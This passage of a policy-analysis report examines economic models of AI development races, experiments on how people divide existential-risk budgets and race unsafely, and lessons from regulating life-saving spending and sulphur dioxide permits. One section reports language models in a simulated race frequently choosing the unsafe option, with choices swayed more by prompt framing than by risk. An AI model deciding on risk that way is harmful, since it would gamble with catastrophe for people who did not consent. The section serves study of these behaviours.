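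The danger can even give a player a reason to deploy first. If a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival win adds 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 points, to the expected loss. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AI worth nothing. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival's AI was safer would wait until its own was worth about 157 points.

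These results depend on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan's comparison assumes that the rival would then deploy immediately, with the same chance of catastrophe. It omits the possibility that both players wait, which would reduce the danger because safety in the model improves with time. D doesn't affect who goes first, but it still affects whether anyone should deploy yet. Tan contrasts the result with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the period before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of moving first.

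Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. Dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but this can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors.

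Tan proposes to eliminate the suicide region by making developers liable for more of the harm or by sharing the prize. In the example above, sharing the prize would require giving the loser about 49% of the value, which leaves hardly any extra reward for coming first.

### When developers hold each other back

A developer's restraint is worth more if its rival notices and responds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard that may jump immediately and may then rise as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

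Each firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh compare *racing*, in which both firms always go at full speed, with *pacing*, in which they advance together along the threshold. They summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing just as unattractive.

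- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

For example, suppose α is 40% a year, β is 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace. If racing carries a hazard of less than 10% a year, each firm prefers racing together to pacing together. A leading firm that slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 points of growth, so it slows only if the hazard exceeds 20% a year. Between 10% and 20%, each firm does whichever it expects the other to do.

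Suppose the hazard is 15% a year and the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. Each firm's position is worth 6.7 years of current profits if both pace and 5 if both race. But a firm that expects its rival to keep racing can't get the better outcome by slowing down on its own.

A greater danger helps in this model, unlike in Tan's, because the firms can respond to each other before the disaster. Faster safety research also helps. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two cut-offs would fall to 4% and 8% a year.

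Still, self-interest supports restraint only when the danger is large compared with the profits at stake. With the same numbers, firms would race if racing carried a hazard of 1% a year. After ten years they would have taken on 100 units of risk, ten times what a society with a 1% budget would allow. The owners of a profitable company may reasonably accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

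### How much racing adds in one scenario

These models show the direction of developers' incentives, but not how much extra risk those incentives create. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the extra risk for a scenario with three developers. The scenario covers the same period as the AI Futures Project's example, which ends when AI outperforms top human experts.

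At each moment, the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S),

where F is capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that capability in the world. It builds up with every month that passes. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every step in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. At the scenario's normal rate of safety research, one year of learning cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

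Each developer chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Gan compares the outcomes using the "value of a month", which is the cumulative hazard avoided if the whole industry takes one month longer:

V = H′(x)/τ(x).

Here x is the share of computing power used for capability research, H′(x) is the hazard that a small increase in that share adds, and τ(x) is the number of months it saves.

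A *common rule*, meaning one limit that binds every developer, would slow the industry until another month of delay removed only 2.5 units of risk. The companies lose the same amount from a month's delay through discounting at 0.25% a month.

A racing developer requires a much larger reduction in risk to justify another month of delay. Its delay protects all three companies, but it counts only its own stake, which triples the required reduction to 7.5 units. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize, which adds another 75 units. The developers therefore stop slowing down when another month of delay by the whole industry would still remove about 83 units of risk.

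The prize for winning accounts for nearly all of that hurdle. In the scenario, a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. If all three arrived a month earlier, nobody's chances would change. The industry therefore takes on a great deal of risk for gains that cancel out across developers.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Months to the final milestone | Probability of catastrophe | Units of risk (approximate) |
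|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% | 1,390 |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 130 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% | 60 |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% | 630 |

The figures in the first row are inputs rather than findings. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan assumed the 50% research share and then adjusted how strongly the prize depends on speed until racing developers would choose that share. The other inputs include the number of developers, a prize worth half of the industry's value, computing power that doubles every six months, and a 40% chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause, which determines how productive safety research is in the model. The 69 months and the 5.8% are results, but they depend on all of these inputs.

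The risk left under the common rule is fairly stable. If the race would take 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would take 84 months and leave a risk of about 4%. If racing carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule would still leave 3.8%, so it would reduce risk by much less. The role of the prize is less certain. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if developers still ignore one another's losses, but only 39% if they already take those losses into account.

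The common rule is also not a social optimum, because it maximises only the companies' joint value. It leaves out what customers gain from better AI, which would favour going faster, and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, which would favour going slower.

The three racing developers in Gan's model are identical, so their marginal benefits per unit of risk are equal. The race therefore satisfies the equimarginal rule across developers, even though nobody chose the total risk. Applying the rule can improve how a fixed risk budget is divided, but it can't make developers stay within that budget.

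### When one developer slows down

Gan calculates that if one of the three developers adopts the common rule's pace on its own, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop in probability is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

This partly reflects how probabilities behave when risks are high. In units of risk, the developer's restraint removes about 550 of the 1,330 units that the common rule would remove, or roughly 40%. About 440 of the 550 come from the developer's own slowdown and about 110 from its rivals' response, so a regulator who counted only the developer's own hazard would underestimate the value of its restraint by a fifth. But the two rivals still create far more risk than any plausible budget would allow.

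The models differ on how rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a company's value. Rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large and speeding up if it is small. The baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small amount of restraint gets almost no response. Since even the direction of the response is uncertain, it would be unwise to assume a particular response when setting a developer's share of the budget.

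More competitors make the race faster. Research takes up 11% of computing power with two developers and 50% with three. With four, it reaches 95%, the highest share the model allows. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common rule's pace if each immediately published all its capability findings. None could then get ahead, and each one's research would raise the risk for a frontier they all shared. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

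### When slowing down adds risk

Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level. Near the racing pace in Gan's scenario, another month of delay removes about 108 units of risk through extra safety knowledge and adds about 26 through longer exposure. The net reduction is roughly the 83 units at which the race settles.

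If the race would take only nine months, the same total danger would fall in a shorter period, so each extra month would add 64 units through exposure and the net gain from delay would be about 46. If safety research achieved nothing, only the exposure would remain, so delay would always add risk and a common rule would slow nobody down. The same is true if all the danger comes from having models in the world, rather than from training stronger ones, and safety research can't keep up.

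If going faster brings benefits and lowers total risk, there is no trade-off, and the ratio of benefit to risk is meaningless. A regulator would have to allow all such changes before applying the equimarginal rule to the rest.

The scenario also fails for short races, because no prize would make developers settle on a 50% research share if the race would take less than about 13 months. Races that short are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan instead keeps the effect of a head start fixed, developers in a nine-month race put 95% of their computing power into research and create a 77% risk, compared with about 10% under a common rule.

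### Audits without a limit on speed

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, and concludes that the accord would not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because the accord sets no limit on speed and a developer in the model therefore gains as much from going faster as it did before.

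Audits could still make AI safer by getting developers to do more safety research. If all three developers raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. They would offset part of the improvement by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With safety research at 25% and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

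More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% with developers' pace unchanged. But developers would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. A regulator that gave developers credit for safety work without limiting their total hazard would therefore reduce risk by less than the same work would at an unchanged pace.

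These calculations don't show how well the accord's audits would work, because the model doesn't include monitoring. An audit that found a serious danger might lead a company to delay a release, which the model can't represent.

### Whether a cap divided in advance would hold

In all of these models, developers would stay within a cap if an authority could measure their hazard and enforce the limit. A voluntary division is much weaker. In Gan's scenario, each developer moving at the common rule's pace would gain by speeding up, so a pledge to keep to that pace would not last.

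Shrinking the prize would make a cap easier to keep. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and nothing else changed, the race would carry a risk of 49% instead of 75%. Windfall clauses could therefore support a risk budget, but they couldn't replace one, because 49% is still far too high.

Whether developers keep to a safe pace also depends on how long one of them can hide a breach. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its new model. Both firms keep to the safe pace until one sees that the other has exceeded it, and then both race. With the numbers used above and a hazard of 12% a year, this agreement holds only if the delay is under about 17 months. At 15%, the delay can be up to four years, because a race would be more dangerous for the cheater too. Outside evaluators who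 can see a company's unreleased models would shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an example.

Developers must also believe that their rivals are willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that can each stop for good but don't know whether the other is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both an immediate stop and an endless race are possible. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever.

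Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate. If a firm will soon learn that its rival has stopped, it loses little by continuing until then, so each may wait for the other. If monitoring becomes faster still, an immediate stop is possible again. A partial improvement in transparency is therefore riskier than it looks, which gives some support to Armstrong and colleagues' worry about information, though for a different reason.

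When risks interact, a fixed division can leave the total risk above or below the cap, even if everyone obeys. In the earlier example of two developers with an even split and a total risk of 10 units, suppose one sells all its permitted activity to the other. If c is 0.2, total activity stays at 7.32 units but the interaction disappears, so the risk falls to 7.32 units and the society could allow more activity. If c is −0.05, the same trade raises the risk from 10 units to 11.72, because the two developers no longer make each other safer. Tradable permits would keep to the cap only if the regulator approved each trade based on its effect on the total risk.

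A society may also abandon a cap if keeping it would delay its developers too long. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the monthly cap allows if safety knowledge didn't improve. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to make up the difference. If a foreign rival would overtake the company after a 12-month delay, the company has 30 months in all. It can then meet both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and probably somewhat more, since it also needs computing power to build the model. Otherwise, the society must either raise the cap or let the rival overtake, and developers who foresee this have little reason to treat their shares as final.

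## Experiments on dividing risk and on racing

The models of racing assume that developers work out what is best for them and do it, and the equimarginal rule assumes that someone can find the best division of the risk. Experiments can test whether people do either. No published experiment seems to have asked people to divide a fixed amount of catastrophic risk among beneficial uses, so the evidence comes from tasks that resemble parts of the problem.

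### Dividing money among existential risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked people to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction and dividing $100 million among three independent disasters. For each disaster, they saw its current probability and how far that would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Half the budget would bring half the reduction. Their aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen.

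Suppose the chances of surviving the three disasters are 10%, 20% and 50%, and the full budget would add 30 percentage points to any one of them. Some possible divisions are:

| Spending ($ million) | Survive first | Survive second | Survive third | Survive all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 33, 33, 33 | 20% | 30% | 60% | 3.6% |
| 100, 0, 0 | 40% | 20% | 50% | 4.0% |
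| 67, 33, 0 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 4.5% |

The last division is best. It gives nothing to the third disaster, even though money would help there as much as elsewhere, because the chance of surviving everything is the product of the chances of surviving each disaster. Raising one of those chances from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance, while raising one from 50% to 60% increases it by only a fifth.

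This is the equimarginal rule applied to cumulative hazard. A little more spending on a disaster removes hazard in proportion to a/(s + av), where s is the current chance of surviving the disaster, a is the amount the full budget would add to that chance, and v is the fraction of the budget spent on it. When the budget is divided in the best way, another $1 million would remove about 10 units of risk from either of the first two disasters, but only 6 from the third.

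In the first experiment, 783 Americans from an online panel each solved six of these problems. They spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by its entropy, which is 0 if one disaster gets everything and about 1.10 if each gets a third. The average was 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best divisions. This difference may exaggerate the error if the researchers averaged people's answers before measuring the spread, because if half the people choose one disaster and half choose another, their average answer splits the money between the two.

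That can't explain the other main finding, that people gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to people's choices and to the best choices. People gave about 80% of the ideal weight to how much money would help, but only 27% to the current chance of survival.

Better explanations didn't bring people's allocations closer to the ideal. In a second experiment, 797 people saw the same problems described in terms of survival instead of disaster. Another 492 also saw how many times more likely they would be to survive each disaster if they spent everything on it, a number that shows which disaster should get money first. The correlation between average and ideal allocations was 0.52 in both versions, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment. The extra number also seems to have confused people, since 59% failed a check question,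 up from about a third.

### How far the finding applies to a risk budget

The dangers in these problems were much larger than any sensible risk budget would allow. In one example from the paper, the disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that the current chance of survival matters little when every risk is close to zero. Adding a percentage point to a 90% chance of survival is worth 10% more than adding it to a 99% chance. If all the risks are below 1%, the difference is at most about 1%.

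Spreading money too evenly could still make it less effective. When risks are small and each dollar helps as much as the last, the best plan puts nearly all the money where it helps most.

Some evidence of misallocation also comes from an experiment with smaller risks and real money. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing their whole bonus and earning nothing more. They could pay a small fee to halve the chance in that round, and pay again to halve it further. The first payment removed 5 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk. Participants nevertheless spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and they lost everything more often than they would have under the best strategy.

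But people sometimes do focus on the weakest link. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2023) reports nine experiments in which people evaluated ways of making one of two requirements for success more likely. They focused on whichever requirement was less likely to be met. Perhaps people notice the weaker requirement when they compare two improvements, but tend to split evenly when they divide a sum of money. If so, a regulator's mistakes might depend on how its staff present the options.

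All three studies are about paying to reduce risk. In a risk budget, the total risk is fixed and the benefits vary, so an even split may do much less harm than in these studies, or much more. In the earlier examples, an even split lost about 1% of the benefit when the curves were smooth and half when the risk curves flattened.

### Showing people whole allocations

Elga and colleagues suggest that decision makers should choose between complete plans, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of comparing projects one at a time. Someone who saw the table above could pick the 4.5% plan without knowing why it was the best. Under a risk budget, the plans would all have the same total risk, so the labels would show total benefit instead. A society also needs to compare complete plans when thresholds make the marginal test unreliable.

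The suggestion is sensible, but Elga and colleagues did not test it. It also moves the difficulty to whoever draws up the plans, who could leave out the best one or get the labels wrong. The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues say the work should be repeated with policymakers. A regulator could use a computer to find the best division, so the findings probably matter more for the legislators and voters who would have to approve it, and who might think an even split looked fairer or safer.

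### Taking risks for a reward

*Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes a task that is closer to using up a risk allowance, because participants gain something by accepting risk. They chose 100 times between a safe option worth half a penny on average and a risky one worth nearly ten times as much. The risky option had a 5% chance of "extinction", after which they could earn nothing more. Each risky choice therefore used about 51 units of risk. There was no limit on total risk, so participants decided both how much to take and when.

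In one version, people kept what they had earned before extinction. The best strategy was to play safe for the first 56 rounds and take the risk in the remaining 44, because early extinction forfeits more future earnings. The 90 participants took more risks towards the end, but they were too cautious overall. About 23% survived all 100 rounds, while 10% would have survived under the best strategy.

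In the other version, extinction also wiped out past earnings, so people should take more risk at first and less as their winnings grow. The 67 participants came close to this. Their survival rate was 57%, not significantly different from the ideal 67%.

People seem to understand, then, that when to take a risk depends on what they stand to lose. A follow-up with three experiments, *Decision making under extinction risk*, also found that participants' broad strategies were fairly good. But participants chased losses and paid too little attention to how much was at stake and to what they would miss after extinction. If voters make the same mistakes, they may accept too much risk early, when most of the benefits of survival are still to come.

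### People in a race

None of these tasks involved a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both chose between a safe option, which moved them forward one step, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a few pence more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won £2, or the two shared it if they tied.

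The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faced no setback. The payoffs below follow from the paper's formulas, and the last column shows what the 338 participants in the main analysis did from the second round onwards.

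| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected earnings each, both always safe | Expected earnings each, both always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair would have earned far more by always playing safe, yet most choices were unsafe. One reason is that a single unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that round carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

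Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Unsafe choices were more common at 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the 10% group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer significant once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. People's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race.

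The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. When it was unsafe, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high. This doesn't prove that people were copying each other, because some pairs may have been bolder than others. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and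 Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them.

The experiment shows that people can race even when both would do better by holding back and each bears the risk they take. It also gives a little reason to doubt that heavier penalties alone would stop a race, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no effect. But a company that could lose billions might think harder about a penalty than people playing for £2.

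Each setback also affected only the player who suffered it. A player could avoid all danger by losing, and at the 90% level the best strategy in the paper's simplified model involves staying slightly behind an unsafe rival. Losing a real race would not protect a developer from a catastrophe that its rival caused. Participants also knew exactly how each choice would affect their risk, whereas developers can only estimate it. Participants had no shared cap on risk and could not make agreements, so the experiment can't show whether developers would respect a division of a risk budget.

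One planned experiment would address some of these gaps. *Stage 1 Registered Report* describes a game in which a group faces extinction risk together, and a version for individuals. Comparing the two should help separate failures of cooperation from failures to understand the risk. The researchers also plan to test whether teaching people the best strategy or letting groups vote improves the outcome.

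### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game, with each model racing against a copy of itself. The models differed enormously. These are the shares of unsafe choices for five of them, with the human figures for comparison:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
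| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-5.4-nano was almost the same as people on this measure, but its sequences of choices differed from theirs. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race by eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none. Most of the other models kept to a few patterns.

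Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost always safe when it was 90%. It made the unsafe choice 33% of the time on average over the first five rounds, which implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. This is very close to the behavior that would earn a pair the most. However, two copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which makes cooperation much easier than it is between rival companies. The result doesn't show how the model would respond to an opponent that raced.

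It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they did not compare with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters could change its choices, even though the game stayed the same.

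In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved roughly as the falling-behind theory predicts. It chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% of the time when last. But the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time whatever its position. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model.

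The description of the executive affected choices far more than position did. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, were almost unrelated to how they played. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for the people who run AI companies. If a company let AI agents decide how much risk to take, its instructions could matter more than the size of the risk.

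## The record from other regulated risks

Governments have long had to divide limited money and allowable pollution among competing uses. In the United States, economists have measured how much the margins differed across life-saving programmes, and Congress created a permit market that helped equalise the marginal cost of cutting sulphur dioxide across polluters. With urban smog, however, a step that looks like progress can lead away from the best outcome.

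### The cost of saving a year of life

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) used published estimates to calculate the net cost per year of life saved for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States, from vaccination to asbestos controls. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while controlling chloroform from paper mills would have cost $99 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

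If the aim is to save as many years of life as possible with a fixed sum, gaps like these mean the money is being spent in the wrong places. Tammy Tengs gives an example in a summary for NCPA, a US think tank. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening programme would save another 192 years of life among the children, at the loss of about three days of life saved by the emission controls.

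Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, estimated the total loss in a 1996 book chapter. They took the 185 measures with national data and asked experts how widely each was used. They estimated that the country was spending $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saving about 592,000 years of life. They then calculated the effect of spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first. It would pay for all the measures that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life saved, and no others, and would save 1.23 million years of life. This would save about 60,000 more lives a year.

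This is the equimarginal rule for all-or-nothing projects. Under the best plan, another billion dollars would save only about 1,700 years of life at the cut-off of $600,000 per year. The average is again misleading, because dividing the billion by the plan's average cost of about $17,400 per year of life gives about 57,000 years.

The gain also depends on how widely the money can be reallocated. Reallocating only the $4.11 billion spent on government regulations would save another 117,000 years of life, less than a fifth of the gain from reallocating everything. A risk budget that gave each developer a fixed share and banned transfers would lose potential gains in the same way.

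Cruder rules sometimes do nearly as well as ranking measures by cost-effectiveness. In an example with ten measures and $210 million, Tengs calculated that the existing allocation saved 7,645 years of life. Putting the most cost-effective measures first would save 9,325 years, and putting those that reach the most people first would save 8,999. With a different set of measures, ranking by the number of people reached might do much worse.

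### Measures that nobody had adopted

The figure of 60,000 lives became famous, and Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder". The law professor Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found a basic problem with the figure. Of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 into effect. Another 31 were bans on asbestos products. The agency never issued ten of these bans, and a court overturned the other 21 in 1991. Yet Tengs's summary describes one of these bans, on asbestos in vehicle brakes, as current practice.

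Tengs told a Senate committee that the study assumed zero adoption for only 20 of its 185 measures. It must therefore have counted at least 59 environmental rules that were never in force as partly or fully adopted. As Heinzerling points out, this would mean the study "moved" money that nobody was spending.

A market in risk permits could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a developer holds permits for 4 units of risk but would create only 1. If it sells the permits for the other 3 to a rival that uses them, total risk rises by 3 units. The total is still within the cap, but the trade has added risk instead of moving it from one use to another.

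Heinzerling also found that the study listed some measures more than once. Controls at phosphorus plants appeared five times. Arsenic controls at glass plants appeared twice, and the earlier list of 587 gives two cost estimates for them from different analysts, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. If the study moved money from the more expensive version to the cheaper one, it would have recorded a gain that came only from the difference between the two analysts' estimates.

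These errors probably affect the verdict on environmental regulation much more than the total gain. Together, the regulations accounted for less than a fifth of the spending. At the cut-off, even the full $4.11 billion would save only about 6,900 years of life, or 1% of the claimed gain, though the loss would grow as cuts reached more cost-effective measures. Heinzerling herself notes that over half of the potential gain was in medicine, and that less than 2% would come from moving money within the EPA. The study was therefore weak evidence for the large regulatory reforms that Graham used it to support.

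Other objections concern what the study counted. It left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, both major reasons for controlling toxins. It also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year today. This lowers the estimated benefit of measures against cancer, which often develops decades after exposure. At the same rate, a billion deaths in 500 years would matter less than one death now, which would make any long-term limit on catastrophic risk almost meaningless.

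*A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (Tengs, 2002) answered each criticism. According to *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (Heinzerling, 2002), Tengs said experts had judged that some firms controlled toxins even without a rule. Heinzerling doubted that firms would voluntarily spend millions of dollars per life saved, and Tengs and Graham never gave her the adoption rates she had asked for. Tengs also pointed out that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. Heinzerling agreed but thought the omissions were worse for environmental rules, since a helmet law doesn't protect ecosystems.

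Tengs and Heinzerling also disagreed about discounting. Tengs argued that without it, a society would always save more lives by banking its life-saving money and spending it later. Heinzerling replied that nobody behaves this way, and that money in the bank can't later prevent the deaths caused by today's pollution.

The argument went beyond this one study. In *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement*, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) tried to discredit the most prominent evidence that regulators routinely make bad decisions. Graham drew on his five years in the White House to argue, in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, that cost-benefit analysis had also protected valuable life-saving rules.

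Without the adoption rates, nobody can rely on the figure of 60,000 lives. The finding that costs vary enormously is much more reliable, because even very large errors in the estimates wouldn't eliminate the variation. The two estimates for glass plants differ by a factor of 22, but phosphorus controls cost about 23,000 times as much per year of life saved as sickle cell screening.

### What sulphur dioxide trading saved

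The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let the plants trade permits ton for ton, which tends to equalise the cost of avoiding another ton across plants. *Efficient Pollution Regulations* (Muller and Mendelsohn, 2007) cites an estimate that trading saved about $150 million a year compared with the older style of regulation.

Trading accounts for only part of the fall in costs. Carlson and colleagues found in *Sulfur Dioxide Control* (2000) that, at plants that switched to low-sulphur coal, better technology and cheaper coal had more than halved the cost of avoiding another ton of sulphur dioxide since 1985.

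Equal costs per ton lead to the best result only if every ton does the same harm. Muller and Mendelsohn tested this with a computer model of air pollution across the United States. They started with actual emissions in 2002 and added one ton of one pollutant at one source. The model then estimated where the pollution would go, how many people would breathe it, and the cost of the resulting deaths, illnesses and lost crops. They repeated this for six pollutants at nearly 10,000 sources, or about 60,000 times.

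According to their summary for the Cato Institute, another think tank, one ton of sulphur dioxide from Hudson County, just upwind of New York City, does as much harm as 50 tons from rural Klamath County in Oregon. The harm can also vary over short distances. A ton of fine particles released at ground level does $23,000 of harm in Chicago and $5,200 in a county 35 miles away. Height matters too, because a tall chimney spreads the pollution out. In New York City, a ton of sulphur dioxide released at street level does as much harm as eight tons from a power plant's 495-foot chimney.

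A market that ignores these differences can move pollution towards the people it harms most. Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011), in *The social cost of trading*, concluded that it was unclear whether the sulphur dioxide market was more efficient than comparable rules without trading.

### Weighting permits by harm

Muller and Mendelsohn proposed replacing ton-for-ton trading with *trading ratios* that reflect relative harm. Suppose a ton of sulphur dioxide from a city plant does $2,000 of harm and a ton from a rural plant does $500. Avoiding a ton costs the city plant $600 and the rural plant $300.

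- If permits trade ton for ton, the city plant buys a permit from the rural plant. The city plant emits one ton more and the rural plant one ton less. Costs fall by $300, but harm rises by $1,500.
- If the city plant needs four rural permits for each extra ton, it won't buy them, because the rural plant would have to spend $1,200 to free them up. Instead, the city plant avoids a ton for $600 and sells the rural plant the right to emit four more, which saves the rural plant $1,200. Costs fall by $600 and harm stays the same.

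The ratio reverses the direction of trade. It also lets total emissions rise by three tons without extra harm, so total emissions are a poor measure of how well the market is working.

Even with trading ratios, the cap can be set at the wrong level. As Tietenberg explains in *Tradeable Permits when location matters*, the efficient outcome is for each source to cut its emissions until the cost of avoiding another ton equals the harm that ton would do. In 2002, a permit cost about $175, while an average ton from the 660 generating units that Muller and Mendelsohn studied did about $900 of harm. The cap was much too loose, and they estimated that the efficient level of emissions was roughly 40% to 70% lower.

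Muller and Mendelsohn estimated in a 2007 draft that a better cap would have been worth between $1.8 billion and $3.3 billion a year, and that adding the trading ratios would have been worth only about another $100 million. *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), the published version, puts the savings from trading ratios higher, at $310 million to $940 million a year. But it also finds that a better cap and wider coverage could save many times more, so the size of the budget mattered much more in this case than how it was divided.

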